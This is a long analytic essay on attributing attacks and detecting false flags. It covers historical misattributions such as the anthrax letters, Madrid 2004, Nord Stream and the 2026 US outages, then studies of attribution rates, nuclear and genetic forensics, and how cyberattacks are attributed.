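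Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines, was in charge of the flask. He had also helped the FBI examine one of the letters. Investigators found that he had worked unusually late in his laboratory on the nights before the mailings, and they suspected him of giving them a misleading sample in 2002. Printing defects on the envelopes led them to a post office in Frederick, the town next to Fort Detrick. Investigators conducted more than 9,100 interviews and 75 searches, and Government Technology described the resulting case against Ivins as strong but mostly circumstantial. He killed himself in July 2008, as the FBI was preparing charges. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone.

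No jury heard this evidence. More than a hundred people had access to the flask or to material from it, nobody found the spores in Ivins's house or car, and some colleagues doubted he could have made the powder without their noticing.

The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its methods. In February 2011, the council's committee published findings confirming that the strain was Ames. It also found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's claim that the spores came from RMR-1029 but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The FBI had not fully explored this possibility. David Relman, the committee's vice chair, said that science alone could not settle where the spores came from, according to KUNC's *FBI faulted for overstating science in anthrax case* (2011).

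The match was also hard to express as a probability. Laboratories had been exchanging cultures for years, so many of the thousand samples were related in ways that nobody had fully recorded. A match in only eight would have been strong evidence if the samples had been a random selection of the world's Ames cultures. The flask also could not have been the immediate source of the powder, because someone would have had to grow new spores from it. Late in its work, the committee learned that tests of samples from an undisclosed overseas site had given inconsistent signs of Ames, and it thought these deserved a closer look.

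The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI replied that science had been only one part of its case. That is fair, because a genetic test can at best identify a culture and cannot show who took spores from it. The evidence against Ivins is far stronger than the evidence against Iraq or Hatfill ever was. If he did write the letters, they were a crude false flag in which an American scientist posed as a Muslim extremist.

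### Three mistakes that investigators corrected quickly

On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Television commentators blamed Middle Eastern terrorists because the method resembled the truck bombing of the World Trade Center two years earlier. Police circulated a description of men of Middle Eastern appearance. Officials stopped Ibrahim Ahmad, a Jordanian-American from Oklahoma City who had nothing to do with the attack, on his way to Jordan, and British authorities sent him back from London.

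The FBI found the right man in two days. An identification number on the truck's axle led agents to a rental office in Kansas and then to a motel where the driver had used his real name, Timothy McVeigh. He was already in jail, because a policeman had stopped him 90 minutes after the explosion for driving without a number plate. The US government had not accused any foreign country, and President Clinton had asked the public not to jump to conclusions. A Muslim civil rights group still counted more than 200 incidents of harassment after the bombing.

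In February 1998, while the United States was assembling forces in the Gulf for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into hundreds of American computer systems, many of them military. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. Some of the intrusions passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and senior officials feared that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen.

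The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had coached them. The traffic through the Emirates was not evidence of their location, because intruders can route a connection through almost any country. FBI agents searched the Californians' homes on 25 February, more than three weeks after the first intrusions. Two days before the searches, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, had reached an agreement with Iraq on weapons inspections, and the strikes did not go ahead. If his talks had failed early, the United States might have been bombing Iraq while some of its officials still thought Iraq was in their networks. Any strikes would have been over the inspections, but the mistake would have given officials one less reason to hold back.

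Spain's government had better grounds for its first suspicion on 11 March 2004, when bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Basque group ETA had tried to bomb a train to Madrid the previous Christmas, and eleven days before the attack police had caught two of its members driving about 500 kilograms of explosives towards the city. The government blamed ETA within hours. The UN Security Council, at Spain's insistence, condemned ETA by name in a resolution that same day.

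Evidence against ETA's involvement also emerged on the first day, when police found a van containing detonators and a tape of verses from the Quran. An unexploded bomb contained a mobile phone whose SIM card led police to the first suspects, whom they arrested on 13 March. The attackers were Islamists. Meanwhile, ministers had kept calling ETA the main suspect. A general election was due on 14 March, and the government had supported the unpopular invasion of Iraq, so an Islamist attack was likely to lose it votes, while an attack by ETA might have helped it. The government lost the election. Many voters thought it had misled them, although ministers may also have found it hard to give up a theory that had been reasonable on the first morning.

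### Crocus City Hall and Nord Stream

Russia's leaders accused Ukraine of an attack that another group had already claimed. On 22 March 2024 gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside Moscow. Islamic State claimed the attack that night and later released a video filmed by one of the attackers. Two weeks before the attack, the American embassy had warned publicly that extremists might attack concerts in Moscow. The video and the warning made the claim much more credible than most.

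President Putin did not mention Islamic State when he spoke the next day. He said the gunmen had been heading for Ukraine, where someone had prepared a way across the border for them. Two days later he acknowledged that radical Islamists had carried out the attack but asked who had ordered it, and the head of the FSB then accused Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Russian police had caught the suspects in a region bordering Ukraine, which is weak evidence that Kyiv hired them. Russia was already bombing Ukraine, so it is impossible to identify a separate act of retaliation. The accusation was opportunistic, and no later evidence led the Russian government to withdraw it.

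The sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines is a less certain case. Explosions on 26 September 2022 wrecked three of the four pipelines, which ran under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. According to a BBC report relayed in DCNews' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream*, the West suspected Moscow but did not accuse it directly. Russia had stopped sending gas through Nord Stream 1 a few weeks before the explosions, and there were reports of suspicious Russian naval movements. Putin blamed the "Anglo-Saxons", meaning the Americans and the British.

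In March 2023 journalists reported that investigators of the Nord Stream explosions were looking at a pro-Ukrainian group and a hired yacht, the *Andromeda*. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, warned that the trail might be a false flag meant to incriminate Ukraine. Prosecutors pursued the lead anyway. They say that a skipper, an explosives expert and four divers, commanded by the former Ukrainian officer Serhii Kuznetsov, sailed from northern Germany and fixed four timed charges to the pipelines. Italian police arrested Kuznetsov in August 2025.

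In a custody ruling that December, Germany's Federal Court of Justice found a "high degree of probability" that a foreign state had commissioned the explosions, and the wording indicates Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *German Court Says Ukraine Linked to Nord Stream Explosions*. Prosecutors charged Kuznetsov in July 2026 and said he had acted on the orders of Ukrainian state authorities (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). His trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October. He and Kyiv deny involvement, and a second suspect is in custody in Croatia awaiting extradition, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (2026).

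Kuznetsov's defence argues that the evidence does not connect him to the attack and that the pipelines were in any case a legitimate wartime target, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Serhii Kuznetsov, The Ukrainian Ex-Officer On Trial Over Nord Stream?*. By late November the court was hearing from people who had met the yacht's crew. cash.ch's *Nord Stream AG vom Strafprozess um Anschlag ausgeschlossen* quotes a lone sailor who ran into them in a Swedish harbour and wondered whether they were sailors. By 3 December the judges had held almost a third of the planned hearings. The trial will last until June 2027 and has no date for a verdict, according to Бойков and Костина (2026) in the Russian newspaper Izvestia's *Следствие подвели*.

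If the prosecutors are right, Western suspicion first fell on the wrong country after a serious attack on European infrastructure, and the attacker was a country that most Western governments were arming. Their caution limited the damage, because they had not formally accused Russia and so had no accusation to withdraw.

### The American outages of November 2026

People can also suspect an enemy when there has been no attack. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for four and a half hours. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had faults on 16 November, and Apple and the National Security Agency's internal network had problems on 17 November. Senator Josh Hawley said that if this was a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", according to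 *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026).

Many people suspected that a cyberattack, possibly by a foreign state, had caused the failures. Rodney Gullatte, who runs a company that tests clients' security by breaking into their systems, told Jones (2026), in *This Is A Cyber Attack. All Day*, that it was definitely a cyberattack. Stuart Madnick of MIT more cautiously called the failures "particularly peculiar coincidences". Al-Aqidi's *America's outages expose a crisis of trust* describes how false warnings of a national blackout spread online and some people bought emergency supplies.

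On 18 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a congressional committee that the outages were separate and associated with "maintenance and technical changes". The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98 percent confident that no adversary was involved, according to The Straits Times' *'Malicious' activity not behind US tech outages, say security officials*. Clayton had already linked the NSA failure to a patch for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Someone had used AI to find the flaw the month before. Several experts suggested that AI tools were now finding flaws so quickly that organisations were rushing to install patches and breaking old systems.

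Hurried repairs would explain why unconnected organisations had trouble in the same week, but not the two largest failures. Microsoft blamed a change in network traffic combined with a defect that had gone unnoticed since July. The FAA's failure began when a contractor's technician installed a router in Arkansas as part of a long-planned replacement of copper lines. Reporters and the public may have created part of the apparent pattern, because after two big failures they were ready to add bank and airline faults that would normally have passed as routine.

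Some questions were still open in early December. According to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*, Representative Dan Goldman repeatedly asked Clayton at the hearing whether internal upgrades had caused the NSA outage, and Clayton would say only that there was no sign of outsiders. The NSA had said little except that its network suffered a "temporary degradation" during maintenance. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained to ABC News, in a report carried by WSB Radio, that nobody had fully explained anything.

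The FAA later gave a more detailed explanation, but it remained in dispute. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, testified on 1 December that the technician, unaware that the fibre-optic line was faulty, had forced the installation through and flooded the network with messages. He called this a preliminary finding, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The next day the transportation secretary asked for an independent investigation of the contractor, and the two sides disagreed about whether it had withheld network logs, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

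The official account is probably right. Both explanations of the FAA failure involve a faulty installation or faulty equipment, and nobody has published evidence of an intruder in any of the main outages. But most of the evidence came from the organisations whose systems failed, and saying there is "no indication" of an attack is a weaker claim than showing what caused the outage.

### Why the first guess goes wrong

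| Case | First suspect | Evidence at the time | Later finding | Time to correction | Force against the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Iraq | Past weapons programme; false report of bentonite | FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, who never stood trial | About five weeks for investigators, longer for the public | None over the letters; invasion in 2003 on other stated grounds |
| Anthrax letters, 2002 | Steven Hatfill | Career in biodefence; past access to Ames | No access to the flask | Six years | None; surveillance and loss of his job |
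| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Middle Eastern terrorists | Resemblance to the 1993 truck bomb | Timothy McVeigh | Two days | None |
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Crisis in the Gulf; traffic through the Emirates | Three teenagers | More than three weeks | None over the intrusions |
| Madrid, 2004 | ETA | Recent ETA plots | Islamist cell | Two days to the first arrests | None |
| Nord Stream, 2022 | Russia | Gas cut-off; reported naval movements | Prosecutors accuse Ukraine; no verdict | Over five months to the first reports of a Ukrainian link | None |
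| Crocus City Hall, 2024 | Ukraine | Gunmen's route after the attack | Islamic State | Claim on the first night; Russia kept to its accusation | No separate act identifiable in a war already under way |
| US outages, 2026 | Hackers or a foreign state | Several failures within days | Separate technical faults, according to officials | Six days to the hearing; some causes still open | None |

Existing enmity contributed to most of these mistakes. Iraq came under suspicion in 1998 and again in 2001, when Washington already regarded it as a threat. Suspecting an enemy first is sensible, and India's first suspicion after the 2008 Mumbai attacks was well founded. But investigators go wrong when they count the enmity twice, first as a reason to suspect a country and then as a reason to read an ambiguous clue as evidence against it. For example, traffic through the Emirates looked like evidence against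 Iraq only to people who already had Iraq in mind.

Resemblance to an earlier attack is a stronger clue when that attack was recent and unusual, as ETA's train plot was, but other groups can use the same method. Resemblance misled people in Oklahoma City and Madrid, although the attackers do not seem to have been imitating anyone. Kahn's warning about an obvious suspect therefore applies to ordinary bombings as well as nuclear ones.

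Pressure to answer quickly makes both errors worse. After the Oklahoma City bombing, broadcasters had hours of airtime and little to report, so they filled the time with experts on the Middle East. Officials who admit they don't know can look weak, and Pischedda and colleagues found that people whose own country has been hit are more willing to name a culprit with confidence. The pressure can also last beyond the first days. The FBI had been investigating the anthrax letters for about ten months without an arrest when Ashcroft spoke about Hatfill.

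Political advantage seems to affect how long an accusation lasts more than how it begins. The Clinton administration gained nothing from blaming foreigners for Oklahoma City, and the theory collapsed as soon as agents had McVeigh's name. Spanish ministers had a reason to keep blaming ETA, but they faced a free press and an election within three days. Putin's government faced neither and kept its accusation. Similarly, after the Argov shooting, Israel's ministers chose to attack the PLO even though police had caught the real gunmen. The pattern is only suggestive, because the cases are few and Hatfill remained under suspicion for years without any obvious political reason.

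### The mistakes nobody has found

A list of wrong first suspicions, like the record of false flags, leaves out the mistakes that nobody corrected. It also leaves out correct first guesses, because few people remember them as guesses.

The known cases probably also make correction look faster than it is, because they leave out mistakes that have not been corrected yet, including any that will take fifty years. The Nord Stream case counts only provisionally, four years after the explosions, and an acquittal in Hamburg could leave open the question of who was responsible.

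The quick corrections also depended on the attackers leaving a lot of evidence. McVeigh used his own name at a motel, and the Madrid bombers left a bomb that did not explode. Wrong accusations are most likely to have gone uncorrected after attacks by more careful people, who would be harder to find.

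## How reliably are large attacks traced to their perpetrators?

Famous mistakes show how blame goes wrong but not how often. In a widely discussed attempt to measure this, *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2013) asked whether a government could give terrorists a nuclear bomb, let them destroy an enemy's city and escape retaliation because nobody knew where the bomb came from. This fear was one of the arguments for invading Iraq in 2003. Terrorists have never set off a nuclear weapon, so Lieber and Press looked at how often investigators had identified the people behind ordinary terrorist attacks.

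### Thirty-six attacks out of thirty-seven

One study of attribution covered more than 18,000 terrorist attacks worldwide between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013). Its data came from the Global Terrorism Database, which researchers compile from news reports and other public sources. The study counted an attack as attributed if those researchers had identified the attacker. They had done so for 40 to 45 percent of attacks, depending on how one codes the data, according to Leah's *Article Review 25* (2013), a published review of the study.

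The share of attacks traced to a perpetrator rises with the number of deaths. It was 40 percent for attacks that killed at most four people and 73 percent for those that killed more than 100, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). The share was highest for attacks in the United States or on the territory of a major American ally. Of the 37 such attacks that killed ten or more people, 36 (97 percent) had a known perpetrator, according to Lieber and Press's *The Sham of All Fears*, a summary for general readers.

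Lieber and Press think the rate rises because governments try harder when more people have died. Replying to readers of the summary, Press wrote that powerful countries devote vast intelligence resources to such cases, put pressure on other governments and "frequently do unspeakable (and unspoken) things" to find out who was responsible. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. Attacks that kill a hundred people tend to come from experienced, well-funded organisations that the police already know about. Journalists also write more about these attacks, which gives the compilers of a database more information.

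Most of the attributions probably did not depend on the terrorists' own admissions. In American University's figures for roughly the same years, researchers could name the attacker about three times as often as anyone claimed the attack. Press pointed out that the United States had firmly attributed the September 11 attacks to al-Qaida well before al-Qaida took credit. Claims of responsibility may matter more for the deadliest attacks, many of which were suicide bombings.

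Thirty-seven attacks is also a small sample. If the attacks were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying attribution rate would be about 86 percent to nearly 100 percent. Worldwide, more than a quarter of the attacks that killed over 100 people had no known perpetrator.

### From the group to the government behind it

A government that armed terrorists might not care whether investigators identified the group, as long as they didn't trace the weapon back to the government. Lieber and Press therefore also had to show how investigators could get from the group to its sponsor. A leader who handed over a nuclear weapon would have to trust the recipients to attack the right target and keep the secret forever. The obvious choice would be a competent group with long ties to the regime, but those ties would make the regime easy to guess. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons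 to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Lieber and Press, argues that Pakistan would not entrust its future to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, and that Iran would not entrust its survival to Lashkar-e-Taiba, which is based in Pakistan.

The list of suspects would also be short, because most terrorist groups had only one or two sponsors. Lieber and Press counted six countries that sponsored such groups, and only Pakistan among them had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Innocent governments would help shorten the list because they would want to clear their names. According to the Wilson Quarterly, for example, Iran and Pakistan both helped the United States gather intelligence after September 11.

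Another reader asked Press whether a government could admit that the bomb was its own but blame a rogue part of its security forces. Press replied by imagining an adviser recommending this excuse to Iran's supreme leader, and predicted that the leader would have the adviser hanged.

Reviewers mostly accepted the argument but doubted that it covered the most likely danger. Leah noted that nuclear material might come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought a deliberate handover was so reckless that the statistics merely confirmed the obvious. It worried more that terrorists would steal some of the world's roughly 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium and build a crude bomb themselves. Press had already conceded that a bomb might fall into a rogue commander's hands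 if the Iranian government collapsed, and that the study had assessed only intentional transfers.

If the material could have been stolen, it could have come from many more places. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* counts nine countries with nuclear weapons and 26 with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks. The list of sponsors can also change, as it did in 2017 when the United States put North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

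The second step also makes framing easier. If investigators infer the sponsor from the group, an attacker who successfully poses as Hezbollah also frames Iran, without having to fake any evidence against Iran itself. Lieber and Press ask whether Israel, after a nuclear attack by Hezbollah, would hold back from punishing Iran because of doubts about who had supplied the bomb. They mean this as a warning to governments that might sponsor such an attack, but Iran would face the same danger if it had supplied nothing.

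### How a successful false flag would be counted

Lieber and Press measured how often an attack had a named culprit, so an attack that perfectly imitated al-Qaida would have counted as solved and raised the attribution rate. The 97 percent figure is therefore not the chance of catching an attacker who frames somebody else, although there is no particular reason to think that any of the 36 solved attacks was a false flag.

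Few of the attackers in the data are likely to have tried to frame someone else. Many wanted credit, and others kept quiet, which leaves investigators with less evidence but doesn't point them to the wrong culprit. The data therefore mostly show how reliably investigators identify attackers who claim responsibility or keep quiet.

Some names in such a database may also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. For example, a database that relies on public reports could reasonably list Chechens as the attackers in the Russian bombings of September 1999, which fall within the period, although their guilt remains unproven.

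The figures also leave out how long attribution took. The Madrid bombings of 2004 are almost certainly among the 37 attacks, because Spain is a NATO ally, and they would count as correctly attributed despite the early accusations against ETA. The anthrax letters, which the FBI took years to attribute, are excluded because they killed fewer than ten people.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that an established group that kills many people in a powerful country and does not claim responsibility will very probably be identified eventually. The evidence is much weaker for lone attackers and new groups, whom intelligence agencies are less likely to be watching already, and weakest for attackers who deliberately imitate someone else.

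### What nuclear debris can reveal

Lieber and Press think the American debate about nuclear attribution focuses too much on laboratory evidence, since investigators mostly solved past terrorist attacks with intercepted communications, informants and tips from allies. But laboratory evidence has an advantage when somebody may be framing an old enemy, because the composition of plutonium does not depend on existing hostilities.

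*Nuclear forensics* is the analysis of nuclear material that authorities have intercepted or that an explosion has left behind. Intercepted material is easier to study. Uranium and plutonium come in several isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, and the proportions depend on the reactor or enrichment plant that produced them. Impurities, crystal structures and surface finishes can provide further clues, according to *Nuclear Forensics*, a report by a working group of two American scientific societies, APS and AAAS.

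Laboratories can also estimate when someone last purified the material. Plutonium-241, for example, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. If D is the number of americium-241 atoms in a sample and P is the number of plutonium-241 atoms that remain, the time since purification in years is roughly

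t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + D/P).

Plutonium with one americium atom for every ten atoms of plutonium-241 is about two years old. That age could help to clear a country of having made the material itself if its only plutonium plant had closed ten years earlier.

An explosion is harder to analyze because it scatters the remaining fuel among newly created radioactive atoms and the remains of whatever stood nearby. Scientists have to feed their measurements into computer models of the weapon, compare the results and try again. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Forensics* (2010) found that, in exercises, American laboratories had worked out the main design features of various devices.

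Someone first has to collect the debris, which is highly radioactive. In the United States this is the job of a task force drawn from the FBI, the army, the air force and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The task force practised near Schenectady, New York, in January 2025 (ExchangeMonitor, 2025) and around Colorado Springs in June 2026 (Mason, *Soldiers, airmen validate readiness during FBI-led nuclear forensics exercise*, 2026).

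The measurements are of limited use for attribution unless scientists can compare them with something. During the Cold War, American scientists analysed debris from foreign nuclear tests, but they usually knew whose bomb it was and wanted to learn how it worked. After an anonymous explosion, they would need samples or records from the country that made the material, and many of these are in foreign archives. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) concludes that a complete worldwide collection is impossible but also unnecessary, because scientists who understand a production process well enough can predict what its products should look like. The report recommends a dedicated American programme to study foreign nuclear materials.

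Nuclear forensic analysis could take longer than a government is willing to wait. APS and AAAS expected the uncertainty to last from days to months. When the United States was testing nuclear weapons, scientists had some results quickly, but the full results took months. The National Research Council said in 2010 that the process was still slower than desired, even in exercises where the laboratories had advance notice and relatively good data. The National Academies found that it had become faster by 2021, partly because laboratories had identified steps they could do at the same time. Any method that needs weeks would still be too slow for leaders under pressure to respond, according to The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*.

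Even a quick and perfect match would identify only where the nuclear material came from. If someone had stolen it, a correct analysis would lead investigators to the country that had lost it. That country might have been careless, or an official might have sold the material without permission, but neither would make its government the attacker. *Post detonation nuclear forensics* calls tracing debris to a particular actor "singularly difficult technically" and adds that the political decisions that follow are also daunting.

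Other assessments are similarly cautious. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, supported better nuclear attribution but considered its value as a deterrent uncertain. A 2009 workshop for American intelligence officials accepted that all the evidence together might not produce a definitive answer, according to FAS's *Nuclear Attribution and Hot Cognition*. Lieber and Press reply that pessimists look only at the laboratory evidence and that talking down American abilities encourages attackers. They are right that investigators would have other evidence, but the number of past terrorist attacks solved without isotopic evidence is weak evidence that investigators could solve a nuclear attack designed to mislead them.

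Forensics may be more useful for clearing a framed party than for finding the true attacker. An accusation against a country becomes much weaker if the isotopes do not match anything it is known to produce, though it could still have used somebody else's material. The National Academies list preventing mistaken attribution among the benefits of nuclear forensics and warn that a mistake could lead to war against the wrong party. An accused country might also be able to have the evidence checked independently, because fallout crosses borders. Laboratories in many countries would have samples to analyse, and no single government could control all the results.

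### Matching engineered DNA to a laboratory

Biological evidence can also identify a source without identifying the culprit. In the anthrax case, comparing samples of a natural strain led investigators to a flask but not to a person. Properly sequencing the genome of the anthrax in the letters would have cost about $500,000 at the time, according to *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*. Sequencing is now far cheaper, which makes such comparisons much easier.

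An engineered organism contains extra clues because its designer had to choose which genes to insert, which stretches of DNA would switch them on and how to join the pieces together. Several DNA sequences can also encode the same protein, and designers differ in which they prefer. *Genetic engineering attribution* is the attempt to identify the designer from these choices, much as an expert might recognise a programmer from a piece of code.

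Most of this research uses plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Laboratories deposit them with Addgene, a non-profit repository that records who made each one. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a neural network on 42,364 sequences from 2,230 laboratories. It identified the right laboratory 48 percent of the time and ranked it in the top ten 70 percent of the time. A random guess would be right once in 2,230 attempts. The network usually relied on a combination of individually common design choices rather than a single distinctive feature.

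Later methods did better. *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that looks for stretches of DNA that an unknown plasmid shares with known ones. Its first choice of laboratory was right 76 percent of the time, and its top ten included the right one 85 percent of the time. The program also shows which stretches led to the match, so in a dispute between governments, outside experts could check whether the match was good evidence of the plasmid's origin.

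Camargo and Soares (2021), in *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids*, trained a model to place each sequence close to its laboratory on a mathematical map. A plasmid is a ring with no natural beginning, so they also trained the model on copies of the sequences that started at different points. The model ranked the correct laboratory in its top ten 90 percent of the time, and 76 percent of the time when trained on only a tenth of the sequences.

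Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge*, report that the best teams in a public competition beat earlier models by 10 percentage points, both at picking the right laboratory first and at placing it in their top ten. Combining the winning models improved the results again. The competition's models could also rule laboratories out more confidently, which is the more useful ability for judging whether someone has been framed.

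Even 90 percent accuracy in the top ten is weak evidence against any particular laboratory. The right laboratory is missing from one list in ten, and at least nine of the ten laboratories on every list are innocent. Such a list could help police narrow their investigation, but it would be weak grounds for retaliation.

These figures also hold only if the designer is in the data. A program that ranks known laboratories will put one of them first even if the real designer has never deposited anything, unless it can also report that none of them fits. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*, the journal version of the competition study, acknowledges that unpublished work and the products of companies, government laboratories and amateurs are often harder to trace. The methods are therefore likely to be least reliable for work from a secret weapons programme, where a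 mistake would matter most.

The figures also don't measure how well the methods would resist deliberate imitation. The laboratories in the data had deposited their work openly and had no reason to disguise their style. Someone who copied another laboratory's habits might mislead a program that looks for those habits. Different laboratories' work can also look similar unintentionally. *Identifying widespread and recurrent variants of genetic parts* lists 217 uncatalogued variants of common genetic parts that researchers had either shared widely or apparently produced independently more than once. An investigator who mistook one of these for a laboratory's signature could accuse the wrong people even if nobody had intended to deceive.

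Some researchers have recently been trying to add a signature deliberately. AI models trained on DNA can write new sequences, and a developer can bias a model's choices so that its output carries a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark. *Securing the Language of Life* (2025) proposes watermarks that pass from the DNA to the protein it encodes. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (October 2026) tested whether software could detect a watermark in sequences from two models.

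The October study describes a detected watermark as statistical evidence, not a certificate of biological origin. Nobody has independently replicated its results, and its experiments did not establish that the marked DNA would work in a living cell. The researchers published the watermark's secret keys to let others repeat the work, so the study cannot show that an outsider would fail to discover a key. Anyone who could reproduce a watermark might be able to make a sequence look like another model's work. Even a genuine watermark would identify only the model that wrote the sequence, which many people may have been able to use.

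## How are cyberattacks attributed, and how well have false flags worked?

False evidence should be much easier to plant in a computer network than in a bomb's debris, because an intruder can copy, edit or delete the data that a cyberattack leaves behind, while the isotopes in debris are hard to change. Hackers have planted false evidence many times. But investigators compare many kinds of evidence, and some kinds take a lot of work to fake.

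### From a suspicious file to an accusation

Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that investigators reduce their uncertainty by degrees, although people often discuss cyberattacks as either solvable or unsolvable. The paper divides attribution into technical, operational and strategic questions, and treats communicating the answer as a further task. The order of the questions varies, because an intelligence tip can start an investigation before anyone has found a suspicious file.

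The technical question is how the intruder carried out the attack. Investigators usually start with an *indicator of compromise*, such as a file that matches known malware or a connection to a suspicious internet address. They then work out how the intruder got in, which computers sent the commands and what the intruder was looking for. In 2011, for example, hackers broke into the security company RSA with an email titled "2011 Recruitment Plan", which an employee had retrieved from the junk folder. In another operation, the malware contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which suggested that the intruders were spies rather than thieves.

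The operational question is what kind of attacker could have carried out the attack. Analysts combine the technical findings with political context and other intelligence, and test competing hypotheses. Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is an extreme example. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the centrifuges and probably some of the same type for testing, which ruled out private groups and most governments.

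Analysts also look for the habits of known groups, which they call *tactics, techniques and procedures* (TTPs). Security companies name these groups independently, so CrowdStrike calls one Russian group Fancy Bear, while Mandiant calls it APT28 and Kaspersky calls it Sofacy (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025, *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*).

The strategic question is who was responsible and why. Damage is a clue to intent, because spies usually avoid breaking anything so they can keep collecting information. But a small power cut might be a warning, a failed attempt to cause a bigger outage, or an accident while the intruder was exploring the network. Rid and Buchanan want senior officials to challenge the analysts' conclusions and, if enough is at stake, to have a separate team repeat the investigation.

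Attribution becomes less certain as the questions become more political. Log files may show how an intruder got in, but malware rarely reveals a motive, and people may assume one out of prejudice. Rid and Buchanan imagine the Saudi government finding that a few Saudi Shia activists had carried out the 2012 cyberattack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, then assuming without enough evidence that Iran had sent them.

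Identifying a person sometimes helps investigators attribute an attack. In 2014 a CrowdStrike researcher was investigating a hacker who used the name "cpyy". Registration records led him to a man called Chen Ping, whose online photo albums showed military hats and buildings. The researcher matched the pictures to the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan found this case convincing, but staff at two other security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of such research.

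A government then has to decide how much to publish and how confident to sound. In October 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described the Aramco attack in a speech and mentioned Iran's activities in cyberspace a few paragraphs later. The press took this as an accusation, although he offered no evidence. In 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers in an indictment that listed their alleged victims and when they allegedly stole files, but it contained little forensic evidence. Rid and Buchanan favour publishing more, because outsiders can add evidence and improve the attribution. However, publishing can also alert the attackers. The operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying operation, dismantled it within an hour of a report by Kaspersky.

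### Which evidence is hardest to fake

Rid and Buchanan do not rank evidence by the cost of faking it, but their examples suggest a rough order.

Words are the easiest clues to fake. Anyone can post a claim of responsibility or put a foreign phrase in a program, but doing it convincingly is harder. North Korean hackers left Russian comments in their malware, and native speakers quickly noticed the mistakes, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Analysts who examined an attack on American banks found some Persian among the Arabic and concluded that the attack came from Iran.

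Working hours are also easy to fake. According to the American indictment, the five Chinese officers' systems checked for instructions only during business hours in Shanghai and paused at lunchtime. Such a pattern is more persuasive when it lasts for years and matches other evidence.

Shared code is weak evidence of a common author if anyone could have downloaded it, and stronger evidence if few people had access to it. Researchers were reasonably certain that Stuxnet and the spying program Duqu had the same authors, because the two shared important code that was not widely available. But secret code can leak. North Korean and Russian hackers both used EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers that was reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

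Infrastructure means the servers and internet addresses from which attackers work. A single connection through a country is weak evidence of who attacked, as investigators of the Solar Sunrise intrusions found in 1998. But hacking groups often reuse their infrastructure to save money, and the companies that rent it to them keep records. An impostor can copy published code but would struggle to fake years of records held by other companies. Infrastructure that a group has used for a long time is therefore among the best technical evidence, unless an impostor has taken it over.

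A skilled group can pretend to be clumsy, but it is very hard to fake a capability one lacks. An unskilled group could not build Stuxnet, for example. In 2015, hackers spying on Peru's military used a stolen digital certificate that had appeared in Stuxnet, apparently to implicate the United States. Microsoft had already revoked the certificate, so using it gave the hackers no obvious advantage. Kaspersky's researchers did not believe the NSA's hackers would have used it.

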